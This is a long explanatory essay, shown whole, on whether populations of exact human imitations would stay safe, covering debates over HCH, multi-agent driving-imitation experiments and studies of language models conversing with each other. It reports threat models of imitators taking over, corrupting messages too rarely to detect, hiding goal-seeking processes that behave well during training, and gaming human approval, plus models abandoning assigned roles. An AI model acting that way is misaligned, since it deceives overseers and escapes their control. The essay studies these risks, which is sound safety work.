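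Steiner called his account of the upward flow pure speculation. The effect depends on how strong the attractors are and how deep the tree is. If there are very many tiny attractors, or if text takes a thousand steps to settle, a tree of ten levels will show little of it. Researchers have since measured something similar in language models, which are not exact copies of people (see the section on experiments in which they talk to each other).

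### Would the same argument doom ordinary research?

One reply to Steiner was that the objection would apply to human researchers as well. If people can solve AI alignment at all, a reliable imitation of them, with more time, should find the same solution. If the imitation would instead drift into some strange attractor, human researchers are presumably drifting into it too.

Steiner agreed that a person's passage through time also has probable attractors. He thought HCH differed because it copies a single psychology, passes everything through small messages and requires answers. The critic replied that developers could copy a whole research community and let the copies talk on a forum, though they should not copy the entire world, because that might include a hostile AI. A copy could spend its first week reading what earlier copies had written and its second week adding to it. The critic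 also said that the participants decide what counts as an answer, and can ask for the most useful thoughts they could have over the next million rounds and pass those on.

Steiner accepted that these problems have fairly obvious solutions if developers have actual imitations of humans. He thought they were harder to solve for systems trained to approximate HCH. So his objection applies mainly to a deep tree of short-lived copies of one person, and is much weaker against a varied community with a shared library.

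The reply also assumes that the copies are about as good at research as the people they imitate. Another commenter doubted this, because HCH is essentially a giant bureaucracy and people are bad at giant bureaucracies. The commenter considered this a more likely cause of failure than self-spreading ideas. It is also more familiar, since anybody who has worked in a large organization has seen examples.

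### "Just a bunch of humans"

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who worked on related training schemes, was more optimistic about the tree. He favored imitative amplification, which trains a model to match the answers of a person who can consult the model. Perfect training would produce HCH. He preferred this to training a model to give answers that such a person would approve of. Perfect training of that kind would produce a tree of people with approval-seeking models between them, and Hubinger thought those models would very likely learn to game human approval. Imitative amplification at least keeps the search for approval out of the tree.

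He argued that HCH is "just a bunch of humans", so there is a strong case that it would be aligned, as long as someone can instruct those humans not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs by hand. A commenter replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

The instruction may leave the tree unable to do much. Another commenter noted that HCH becomes trivially safe if its members are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim that it is safe means little without a claim about what it can do. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view as a prediction that people with careful instructions would be more likely to form an HCH that is too weak than one that is unaligned.

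Message length makes this trade-off sharper. Some researchers feared that a copy might read a text that corrupts it, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, and then try to corrupt the others. Very short messages leave less room for such a text. But if each copy sees only a few words, the tree could probably do complicated things only by running a program that none of the copies understands, as in Yudkowsky's room. Hubinger thought that copies would need long messages to accomplish much.

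A copy corrupted in this way is also more dangerous than Steiner's flashing lights, because it wants to spread the idea and can rewrite the argument for each reader. The idea then no longer depends on accurate copying, so Steiner's point about fragile messages is somewhat reassuring only as long as no copy in the tree becomes an adversary.

### When a copy works out what it is

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to AI safety discussions, asked whether the copies that manage other copies in Michael Cohen's plan would know whom they were managing. If they did, they would probably suspect that they were imitations too. Dai thought Cohen was therefore assuming both that the model would generalize correctly to a situation far outside its training and that real people in that situation wouldn't panic or do something dangerous. He also asked whether some of the managers might start wanting to reshape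 the world according to their own ideals.

Even if the imitation is exact, copies of trustworthy people might not stay trustworthy among other copies. Cohen argued that if the real humans don't wonder whether they are real or try to take over the world when called in to choose the next action, an accurate imitation won't either. He considered these worries minor compared with the usual dangers of advanced AI, and doubted that copies of well-adjusted people would kill everyone, however strange their situation became.

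"Exact copy" can mean two things, which complicates the test. It can mean a system that produces the same text as the clerk, given the same text. Suppose the thread mentions nine thousand other copies of her. The real clerk can see her desk, so she knows she is not a copy and may take the remark for a joke. A system that matches her output exactly will therefore write like somebody who is sure she is human. For example, it might promise to phone a supplier after lunch.

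An exact copy can also mean a simulation of the clerk herself, as in Steiner's version of HCH. Her surroundings are simulated too, and if the evidence is good, she may correctly conclude that she is a copy. Nobody can test how the real clerk would react to this, because she can't be in that position. The nearest substitute would be to persuade a real person that she was a simulation and watch what she did, which is hard to do convincingly and harder to justify.

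For copies of the first kind, Cohen's test follows almost directly from the definition of a human imitator, and his answer to Dai is good as long as people can actually be called in. Dai also doubted that, in practice, real people could review everything a fast copy had read. For copies of the second kind, the answer depends on a guess about the way well-adjusted people would respond to very disturbing news.

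### Does the argument from human history cover a population?

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter base their argument on two facts about people: nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who predicts an imitator would do both should have to justify every step carefully. They consider a single imitator throughout and do not say whether the argument extends to a population of imitators.

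The first fact is true of human populations but much less useful for predicting what copies would do, because it reflects what people have been able to do as well as what they have wanted. Some conquerors would gladly have ruled everyone, but they had one lifetime each, depended on allies with plans of their own, and met resistance from people about as capable as they were. The 10,000 copies of the clerk, at fifty times human speed, do the work of 500,000 clerks. They may also agree with each other far more than 500,000 separate people would. No group of humans has gained total control either, but every one of those groups consisted of people who differed from one another.

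The second fact, about what people want, extends better to copies. If the clerk would never knowingly accept human extinction, neither would any exact copy of her, and a plan that required thousands of copies to accept it should fail. But in Yudkowsky's room nobody knowingly accepts the outcome, because nobody sees it coming. The argument from history is therefore much better protection against a conspiracy of copies than against a process that none of them understands.

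Rare states of mind also matter more in a population. Suppose that on one working day in a million the clerk would do something ruinous, perhaps after a cruel message at the end of a terrible week. A single clerk would almost certainly retire first. The copies together work 500,000 clerk-days every day, so if they met such days as often as she does, one of them would do something ruinous about every two days. One copy acting alone would not amount to a takeover, and the other copies would usually object. But if the cause was an announcement that all of them had read, they might all be affected, and none might object.

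Cohen thought that real people could control even seven billion imitations, because whoever supplies the imitations' inputs can easily reward and punish them and can watch everything they do. He called this "a dictator's dream" and compared it to maintaining power over a vast number of humans, which seemed to him, historically, to be a solvable problem. Dai was not convinced that anyone had solved it robustly, and he worried that so much power would corrupt the real people who held it.

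One of the paper's rebuttals is also weaker for a population of imitators. Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that "humans on Earth wrote this" better explains human-written data, unless somebody deliberately sets up such a story. In an office of copies, nobody has to set it up, because ordinary messages truthfully mention thousands of AI systems at work. They also reply that a human author can describe a takeover in fiction but can't write a plan that would succeed in reality. This is persuasive for one author but less clearly so for the equivalent of 500,000 clerks, although exact copies of the clerk would have no particular reason to try to write one.

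Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning systems. A law that exempted imitation learners by type of algorithm would cover the office of 10,000 copies as well as the single imitator they defend.

### Objections that need an imperfect copy

Several other well-known arguments against imitation fail if the copying is exact. David Krueger's 2019 paper *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a system trained to imitate people will learn that they plan, but may learn the planning slightly wrong. The human might look only a few months ahead, or want only a limited amount of anything, and the AI might infer a planner without those limits. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever behaved as though every task began with taking over the world, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough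 to notice that humans don't act this way.

Another argument is that a goal-seeking process inside the imitator could behave well during training so that it can pursue its own ends later. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training, such a process would only allow the real imitation to go ahead. Something inert could do the same, so training should replace the process with something simpler. They are less confident in this reply than in their others because it depends on how the network is built.

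Yudkowsky thought that near-exactness might provide very little assurance, depending on how the copy differs from the original. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less clever would be about as trustworthy as he is. But passing as human in conversation wouldn't rule out any harm that a human judge can't detect. Yudkowsky also thought that faithful copying is harder than it looks. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a Go master than one that imitates the master's play so closely that a scholar can't tell the difference. And the copy would have to be faithful even in strange conditions, such as being one part of an enormous bureaucracy.

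A rough calculation by Christiano shows how difficult it would be to detect a dishonest imitator. If the copies send a quadrillion messages, the imitator could corrupt a billion of them by shifting only about a millionth of its probability away from what the human would write. Each comparison with a real human then provides about a millionth of a nat of evidence against it, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons. If each comparison takes a person a day, that is roughly 19,000 years of work. Christiano thought that, under plausible assumptions, cleverer methods could reduce this to a few comparisons per bad imitator.

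He considered perfect imitation implausible and was not counting on it. He hoped that a more capable overseer, with some insight into how a weaker system reached its decisions, could spot harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations in which a system would behave worst. If both were possible, the imitations could be much less competent than people without becoming dangerous. He wrote that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

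### What survives perfect imitation

Exact copying rules out Krueger's planner, the hidden goal-seeker and the dishonest imitator. Yudkowsky's point about understanding, Steiner's attractors and the comparison with human society still apply. Dai's worry about copies that recognize their situation applies in part, as a question about how real people would react to the discovery.

All the remaining arguments are about ways humans fail, and their strength depends heavily on how the copies are set up. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when copies live for a day and see only fragments. Steiner's is strongest when all the copies come from one person and pass short messages through many levels. Neither objection gives much reason to distrust a few dozen long-lived copies of different people who can read each other's work and argue about it.

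Researchers can test some of this without building copies. They could give real people the same short shifts and narrow messages, pass their answers up a tree, and check whether the result is better than one person could manage alone. Such a test can't reproduce a true monoculture, since the participants are all different people, and a tree of 88,573 people would be expensive. But a tree with three levels below the top needs only 40 people, enough to see whether a mistaken idea tends to spread or disappear on its way up.

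## Experiments in driving simulation and cooperative games

Researchers can test imitators more directly in simulated traffic than in an office, because they can run the same imitator once among recordings of human drivers and once among copies of itself. The simulator moves the recorded cars exactly as people drove them, and crashes are easy to count.

The results are also easier to interpret because the recordings already show how people behave when every driver is human. A perfect imitator could replace every driver without changing the statistics of the traffic. If the traffic gets worse, the cause must be copying errors, or gaps in the recordings that those errors lead into, since people drove the same roads without the same trouble. For the same reason, these experiments can't show where humans themselves would fail, or anything about arrangements that nobody has tried.

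### From one car to a hundred

Developers of self-driving cars want to test them in simulated traffic, which is useful only if the other cars behave as if people were driving them. By 2018, researchers had imitators that could drive one car on a highway fairly realistically. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) used such an imitator to drive many cars at once.

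The driving experiments use recordings of two US highways, with 45 minutes of traffic from each. Every run starts from a recorded moment, with every car in its recorded position. For the next 20 seconds, the imitator controls some of the cars while the rest follow their recorded paths. Ten times a second, the imitator receives the speed and lane position of each car it controls and the distances to nearby objects, then sets how much the car accelerates and turns.

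The imitator learned through generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a second network called a critic. The critic receives examples of a driver's situation and action, and learns to score human examples higher than the imitator's. The imitator then learns, by reinforcement learning, to raise its score. Because it drives in the simulator throughout training, it encounters the results of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them.

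This protects the imitator only if it drives in surroundings that match its training. In single-car training, every neighboring car follows a recorded path. If the imitator drifts towards the edge of its lane, the car beside it still drives as the human did, so the scene stays fairly close to the recordings. If copies of the imitator drive all the cars and one drifts half a meter, the copy in the next lane has a car closer to it than human drivers usually come, and it may brake or swerve oddly. The copy behind then faces a gap that no human left. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that small errors in one vehicle can disrupt its neighbors until many cars in the scene fail.

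PS-GAIL (parameter-sharing GAIL) addresses this shift by training the imitator among copies of itself. One network drives all the controlled cars, each from its own viewpoint, and learns from their pooled experience. Because the other cars' behavior changes as the network learns, the researchers increased the number of controlled cars gradually. They added 10 cars every 200 rounds for 1,000 rounds, then ran a final 200 rounds with 100 cars.

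In a comparison of the two kinds of imitator over 10,000 runs with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded positions, lane offsets and speeds. Its advantage was greatest towards the end of each 20-second run. Its cars also collided less, braked hard less often and spent less time off the road.

A further test varied how many cars the imitator drove, while the rest replayed their recorded paths. The single-car imitator's position error climbs steeply as it takes over more cars, while PS-GAIL's rises much more slowly. Some increase is unavoidable for both, because even a perfect imitator would not repeat exactly what each driver did that day, and small differences between cars soon add up. Both imitators had networks of the same size, the same number of training rounds and equally large batches of experience, so extra practice is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The main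 difference was that the single-car imitator trained among recorded cars, while PS-GAIL trained among copies of itself.

This is good evidence that an imitator can work well among people but badly among copies of itself, even in an arrangement that people know well. But it covers only 20 seconds of driving, so it doesn't show whether errors would level off or keep growing over an hour.

### Stable traffic can still be unlike human traffic

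PS-GAIL made the imitators more stable, but its critic scores each car separately, from that car's viewpoint. Each car's actions can therefore look plausible even when patterns across the whole road, such as how often cars change lanes, are wrong.

In a follow-up, *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) reported that PS-GAIL still had significant room to improve on collisions, hard braking and off-road driving. They added direct penalties for all three to the imitator's score. The penalties reduced these problems, as expected, and also brought the number of lane changes, the time gaps between cars and the distribution of speeds closer to the human data, although no penalty was applied to any of these. PS-GAIL's original traffic was therefore less humanlike than it could have been, in ways that counting crashes would not show.

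The penalties worked because the researchers already knew what bad driving looks like. A rule against leaving the road is easy to write. An office has some similar rules, such as never paying the same invoice twice, but much of what makes the clerk's work good is harder to write as a rule.

Sharing one network among all the cars has another drawback. The 2019 paper points out that the network learns an average of drivers who differ, which makes the simulated traffic too uniform. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a related problem on a simulated oval track, where the imitated drivers had four styles, including aggressive and passive. A GAIL imitator captured the differences in style for about 10 seconds and then drifted towards an average driver.

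The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that multi-agent imitation can produce traffic in which everyone responds alike to the same situation. It identifies counterfactual validity as the most fundamental concern, meaning whether simulated drivers respond as people would in situations absent from the recordings.

### The same imitator among recordings and among copies

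Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings more recently in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They tested SMART, an imitator that predicts movements one token at a time, as a language model predicts text. In 10,000 nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, SMART either drove one car among recorded road users or controlled every road user. The researchers repeated the test with versions of SMART trained on different amounts of human driving.

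| Human driving data | Collision rate among copies | Collision rate among recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11.9% | 32.0% |
| 30 minutes | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| 3 hours | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| 30 hours | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% |

SMART collided more often among copies with 30 hours of data or more, as the highway experiment would suggest, but more often among recordings with three hours or less. The low-data result is probably because recorded road users can't react. If a clumsy imitator moves into another road user's path, a recording will hit it, while a copy may brake. Real people also react, so tests among recordings probably overstate how often an imitator would crash among them.

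The paper's text gives the best version's collision rates as 6% and 1.6%, but the lower figure leaves out collisions that SMART did not cause. The gap is 1.7 percentage points when every collision is counted. Even this smaller gap is hard to interpret, because SMART's off-road rate was 53.5% when it controlled every car and 1.1% when it controlled one. The 53.5% rate hardly changes with the amount of training data, so it may be due more to the set-up of the test than to copies of SMART disrupting each other's driving. Whatever the cause, it casts some doubt on the collision rates from the same runs.

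An earlier experiment found almost no gap. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a plain imitator on 30 minutes of driving and tested it on 10,000 new scenes with about 12 vehicles each. Its collision rate was 14.4% when it drove one randomly chosen car while the others followed recordings, and 14.1% when it drove every car. It reached its destination slightly more often among copies of itself, 49% of the time against 44%.

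So copies do not always make each other worse. But this experiment was poorly suited to detecting the problem:

- The imitator drove so badly in both settings that, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge, it is difficult to tell whether it had trouble coordinating with other cars.
- More than 70% of the paths in the data never cross another vehicle's path.
- The simulator removes any car that crashes or leaves the road, which limits how far its mistake can spread.
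- The imitator drives for only eight seconds.

The highway experiment had up to 100 copies on the same road for 20 seconds, which gave errors far more opportunity to spread. Together, the results suggest that the harm depends on how closely the copies interact and for how long. An office of 10,000 copies that write to each other all day would interact closely and for a long time, so its risk would be high.

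### Driving well with copies and badly with people

Much recent work trains simulated drivers by self-play, in which the same model drives every car. The drivers earn a reward for reaching their destinations and, in some versions, lose reward for crashing or leaving the road. This can make copies good at avoiding each other, but the reward doesn't require them to drive as people do. The plain self-play drivers that Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested had a collision rate of 8.9% among copies and 27.3% among cars replaying recorded human driving. A similar problem has appeared in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, agents trained by self-play develop conventions that suit each other but work poorly with human partners.

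A model trained only with copies of itself can therefore do well in every test with those copies while moving away from human behavior. Similarly, someone who tested only how well an office staffed by copies of a clerk worked together could mistake smooth cooperation for evidence that the copies still act like the clerk.

To keep self-play closer to human driving, researchers penalize the model for straying from an imitator trained on human data, much as developers keep chat models near a base policy. In the 2024 experiments, the penalty cut the collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7% when the model drove among recordings, and from 8.9% to 6.4% when it drove among copies of itself. The 2026 version combined 30 minutes of human driving with roughly 60 years of simulated driving. Its collision rates were 2.0% among recordings and 0.2% among copies, compared with 2.7% and 1.0% for self-play without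 the penalty.

The penalty also made the cars keep larger distances and give way more at intersections. Cars without the penalty finished a scene faster, in 38 steps on average instead of 64, and had more violent collisions. Of the collisions they caused, 23% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for a version with the penalty.

Even so, the self-play drivers resembled people less than SMART did on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that scores how closely the movements of simulated road users match the distribution of recorded ones. SMART scored 0.755, self-play with the penalty 0.725 and self-play without it 0.680. Yet SMART had the highest collision rate of the three in both settings when every contact is counted as a collision. A high resemblance score was not enough to make it safe, which is a problem for any imitation guarantee based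 on average resemblance.

Other projects differ in how much human data they use. *SPACeR* (2025) trains up to 64 cars at once by self-play and keeps their behavior close to that of a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) uses no recorded driving in training, although its evaluation measures how well the cars match human traffic. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains by imitation, and reports steadier training than PS-GAIL and the best realism at the time on the 2025 Waymo benchmark.

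The benchmark compares simulated cars with traffic that people produced, so even a high realism score can't show how a person would respond to a situation that only copies create. The penalty for straying from a human imitator applies in every situation the copies reach, but an imitator that learned from 30 minutes of ordinary driving may be a poor guide to what a person would do in a strange one.

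### Teaching one agent while copies play the others

Teams need to coordinate more closely than cars on a highway. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Le, Yue and colleagues (2017) used tracking data to imitate the defenders of professional soccer teams. They noted that each simulated player must cope with the other players' imperfect predictions as well as its own. Their method therefore runs all the players forward together for a few steps, gives each one the others' resulting positions, and trains it towards what the real player did next.

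The runs start short and lengthen gradually, because a long run can take the simulated team far from the real team's positions. The recorded move may then be the wrong one to imitate. If the simulated defenders have opened a gap on the left, a real defender would probably cover it, but the recording shows only what he did when there was no gap.

A person taking part in training can show the agents what to do in such cases. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) introduces round-robin behavior cloning, in which a demonstrator controls one robot while the others follow whatever they have learned so far. The demonstrator then moves to the next robot, and the robots retrain at regular intervals on the demonstrations collected for each. The paper compares this method with joint behavior cloning, which learns from demonstrations in which the demonstrator controls the whole team at once.

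The comparison covered four simulated tasks for teams of two or three, such as pushing a heavy package together or balancing a load on a line. The demonstrator was a program trained by reinforcement learning. R2BC matched or beat joint cloning on all four tasks, even though this program could coordinate the whole team almost perfectly, which should have favored joint cloning. Near-perfect demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from a teammate's mistake. With R2BC, the demonstrator has many mistakes to correct because its teammates are only half-trained.

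R2BC became unreliable when the other robots stood still or moved at random during demonstrations. This suggests that the demonstrator needs to work with the actual learners and their mistakes. Giving each robot its own network helped on two tasks, even with the original joint demonstrations, so some of R2BC's advantage over joint cloning may come from the separate networks.

Mattson and colleagues also gave demonstrations themselves in a simulator, 240 for each method and task, and ran the trained policies on three real robots. R2BC scored 5.9 times as high as joint cloning at pushing a block. It scored 3.25 times as high at navigation, but that difference was not statistically significant without human help during the run. Each comparison used only five starting positions. Joint cloning also required one person to demonstrate for three robots at once, which was difficult and sometimes meant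 working the sticks of two game controllers laid on a table. The real-robot results therefore partly reflect worse demonstrations for joint cloning.

In the office, the same method would put the real clerk at one desk for a day while copies worked at the others. Developers would retrain the copies on her answers and then move her to a different desk. Her answers would narrow the coverage gap by adding examples of how she responds to imperfect copies, which her old mail lacks. But the copies would have to slow down to her pace, and a method that works for three robots might not work for 10,000 desks. The records would also cover only one person among copies, so developers could not use them to tell whether an office full of people would fail in the same arrangement.

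Imitators that use language can also persuade each other of their mistakes, a further difficulty that none of these experiments test. The cars and robots affect each other only through their positions and movements. A clerk who misunderstands an invoice can argue convincingly for her reading to everyone she writes to.

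## Experiments in which language models talk to each other

When two language models talk without a person, each reads only what the other has written, as most copies in the clerk's office would. Researchers have recorded thousands of these conversations. Some end in loops, others in lavish mutual praise, and in some a model abandons the role it started with.

Such results may have causes other than imitators talking to imitators. Almost all the models are chat models, so the cause may be the training that made them assistants. Some models were given no task, and others had to keep talking for longer than people normally would, which could also explain the results. To rule these causes out, researchers would need pairs of people to hold the same conversations under the same rules, but the experiments on whole conversations have instead compared models with other models.

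### Copies of Claude with nothing to do

In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic connected two instances of the company's model Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". They analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns each for the model's system card (May 2025), a report on how it behaved in testing.

In 90% to 100% of conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic's system card calls this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state but doesn't give the exact share of conversations that reached it.

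Small tendencies may grow with each exchange. If each reply is 5% warmer than the last, the warmth more than quadruples after thirty replies. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the effect to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated pictures, where repeated copying ends in caricature. This would explain why the conversations intensify, but not why they intensify in that direction.

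The set-up also seems to have contributed. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically with thanks and before any spiritual language. Having a task probably made the state less common too. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. But Claude's partner in those tests was an automated auditor, which may also have lowered the rate.

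Anthropic repeated the free conversations with several generations of Claude for its card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), again running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations but was absent from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended 66% and 57% of their conversations, respectively, by exchanging single emoji. Mythos Preview ended 55% of its conversations in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end.

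All these models learned from large amounts of human text, so the differences in how their conversations end probably come mostly from later training, although Anthropic may also have changed the text. All of the models lost direction. Some instances invented a small task to do together but dropped it within a few turns. Two people told to keep typing without being given a subject might also end up sending each other emoji.

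### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and the four-day working week. One debater received reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it. The debaters were either instances of the same model with no further training (self-play) or different models (mixed pairs). The main comparison covers seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.1.

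To follow a debate, Ko and Geiping converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Messages on the same topic, such as zoos, get similar lists whichever model writes them, so the researchers subtracted the topic's average list from each message's list. The remainder mostly reflects differences in how the models argue. A debate is then a path through a 384-dimensional space, with each message as a point on it.

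In self-play, the paths started close together and then separated, and each model tended to finish in its own region. The regions were similar when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds, and the models still separated when they were neutral "discussants" instead of opponents. This is good evidence that where a path ends depends on the model, not only on the topic or the assigned sides.

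It is weaker evidence for attractors as Steiner described them for exact human copies, where text keeps producing more text of the same kind. An attractor should make conversations that start on different topics more alike, but for five of the eight models measured, responses to different topics were more spread out at the last turn than at the first.

One of Ko and Geiping's measures also indicates separation regardless of the data. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own endings, and treat a result above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers, so the result is above 1 even if both models' endings have the same center. For Nvidia's Nemotron model, the paper's figures imply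 that the squared distance to the nearest rival's center is a little under a third of Nemotron's own spread, so its region is real but broad and not far from its rival's.

### Which model moves the other

In mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner. Let s_A and s_B be the points where models A and B finish in self-play on some topic, and m_A the point where A finishes when it debates B. The pull on A is

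α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

α is 0 if A has not moved towards B's usual ending and 1 if it has moved the whole way in that direction. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Haiku also moved less than each of its partners. The gap was widest with Nemotron, whose pull was 0.54 higher than Haiku's, and was only 0.04 with Qwen 3.5.

GPT-4.1 nano's score is hard to interpret because the model appears in only one of the 17 pairs whose results the paper lists. Its partner in that pair is GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 nano may be easy to influence in general, or it may just be similar to GPT-4o mini.

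The pull would also tend to be positive even if partners had no influence. A model's self-play ending has random quirks that its partner's ending doesn't share. A second self-play run wouldn't share them either, so it would appear to have moved slightly towards the partner. Comparing α with the value from such a second run would show how much of the pull comes from the partner's influence.

A simpler measure compares how far apart two models' final messages are when they debate each other with how far apart they are when each model debates itself. On average, the final messages were 23.6% closer together when the models debated each other. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Some of this closeness is probably due to subject matter, because the last two messages of one debate about zoos are more likely to both concern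 elephants than the last messages of two separate debates.

The analysis of the text itself is more convincing. Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message from 0 to 1 on eight traits, such as agreement, flattery and rebuttal. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself the most, with an average score of 0.33, compared with 0.12 for the next model. Other models made more of these comments when talking to Haiku than in self-play. Similarly, models flattered more when talking to Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than in self-play. So models pick up each other's habits, and some spread their habits more than others.

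Opinions followed a less regular pattern. After every turn, each model saw the whole conversation and rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When two instances of the same model talked without assigned sides, their ratings settled at a level typical of that model and didn't become steadily more extreme. In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral from both sides. Some GPT debaters assigned to oppose a position came to support it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

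This suggests that using a mixture of models in an office of copies won't necessarily balance out their tendencies. If the effect carries over from pairs to groups, one model that resists influence could sway many that are easily influenced. But people also pick up each other's phrases during a long argument. Ko and Geiping don't compare their debates with matched debates between people, so they can't show whether the models influence each other more than people would.

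### How disagreement turns into agreement

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, examined how often two instances of the same model come to agree. They gave the instances opposite preferences between two options, A and B, with no objectively right answer, and had them argue for 10 rounds. They used three open-weight chat models and five sets of scenarios. Each reply ended with a choice of A or B, which the researchers removed so that the other instance saw only the arguments. They analyzed only conversations that began in disagreement.

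It was hard to see a pattern in any single conversation, so Simhi and colleagues pooled them. For each model and set of scenarios, they counted how often a disagreeing pair agreed in the next round, which gives a probability b, and how often an agreeing pair fell out again, which gives a probability a. They then treated the conversation as a Markov process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. If a and b stay constant, the share of pairs in agreement after t rounds is

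p(t) = b / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t].

Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.05. Then 20% of pairs agree after one round and 61% after five, and the share levels off at 80%.

This formula missed the observed share by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a constant rate of agreement and 6.3 for a version that also used the round before last. Two probabilities therefore predict a population of conversations fairly well. Pairs may still differ greatly, since some might give way at once while others hold out.

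The researchers applied the same pooling to the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from this activity whether a model agreed with its partner. Within a single conversation, the estimate reversed direction on more than half the turns. Averaged over all conversations at each turn, it was related to the share of pairs in agreement by a power law of the form c × p^g + k. The formula has three adjustable constants and each curve covers only about ten rounds, which makes the fit less impressive.

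When the model changed its mind, its stated choice shifted before the internal estimate did. This might mean the model gives in before it is convinced. But the researchers trained the classifier behind that estimate only on turns before the first change of opinion, so the estimate may be less reliable afterwards.

The same tendency could be a problem if two copies of the clerk check each other's invoices. An objection raised in round one might be dropped by round five, even if neither copy had found a good answer to it. These experiments can't show whether agreement makes decisions worse, because none of the choices had a right answer. Simhi and colleagues also didn't compare the rate of agreement with that of two people, who often agree as well after ten rounds of argument.

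### When a customer starts acting like a seller

Copies in an office would also need to keep to their own jobs. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoing* with more than 2,500 conversations between chat models. In most, one model acted as a customer and the other as a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Sometimes the customer began to talk like the seller. In one case, a model that was supposed to be booking a room proposed a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

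This happened in roughly 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model and the type of negotiation. GPT-4o did it in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply negotiations. The first slip came at turn 7.6 on average. Another model identified the slips, and people who reviewed 150 of the conversations agreed with it 91% of the time.

Because 93% of negotiations ended in a deal, a firm that counted only completed sales would have missed that models were losing their roles. Reasoning before answering helped only slightly, lowering the share of conversations in which this happened from 37.7% to 32.8%. Explicitly telling the model playing the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue did not eliminate the problem either.

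The best remedy required each model to name its role in every message. This lowered the rate to about 9%, but Shekkizhar and colleagues tested it only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They left out Google's Gemini 2.5 models, one of which had the highest rate, so the 70% and 9% figures are not directly comparable.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that a human partner would normally steer a model back to its role, which is plausible, but their main experiments include no human partners for comparison. The models' training may be another cause. Models playing customers lost their role more often than models playing sellers, possibly because training had emphasized the company's side of such conversations, which is the side chat models usually take.

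If so, the gap is mainly in the assistant's training, and an imitator trained on real customers' emails might do better. When Shekkizhar and colleagues tested conversations between a doctor and a patient, most models kept to their roles, though Llama-3.1-8B left its role in 30% of cases. A direct test would keep the customer model fixed and replace the seller model with a person in half the conversations.

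### Base models and real people

If assistant training causes these patterns, they should be weaker in base models, which have learned only to predict text. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 conversations between two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, in which each model took 25 turns. The conversations started with sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers. In 35 of them, the models fell into repetition. One conversation began with train stations at night and ended with a list of local shops and offices that the speaker liked to visit.

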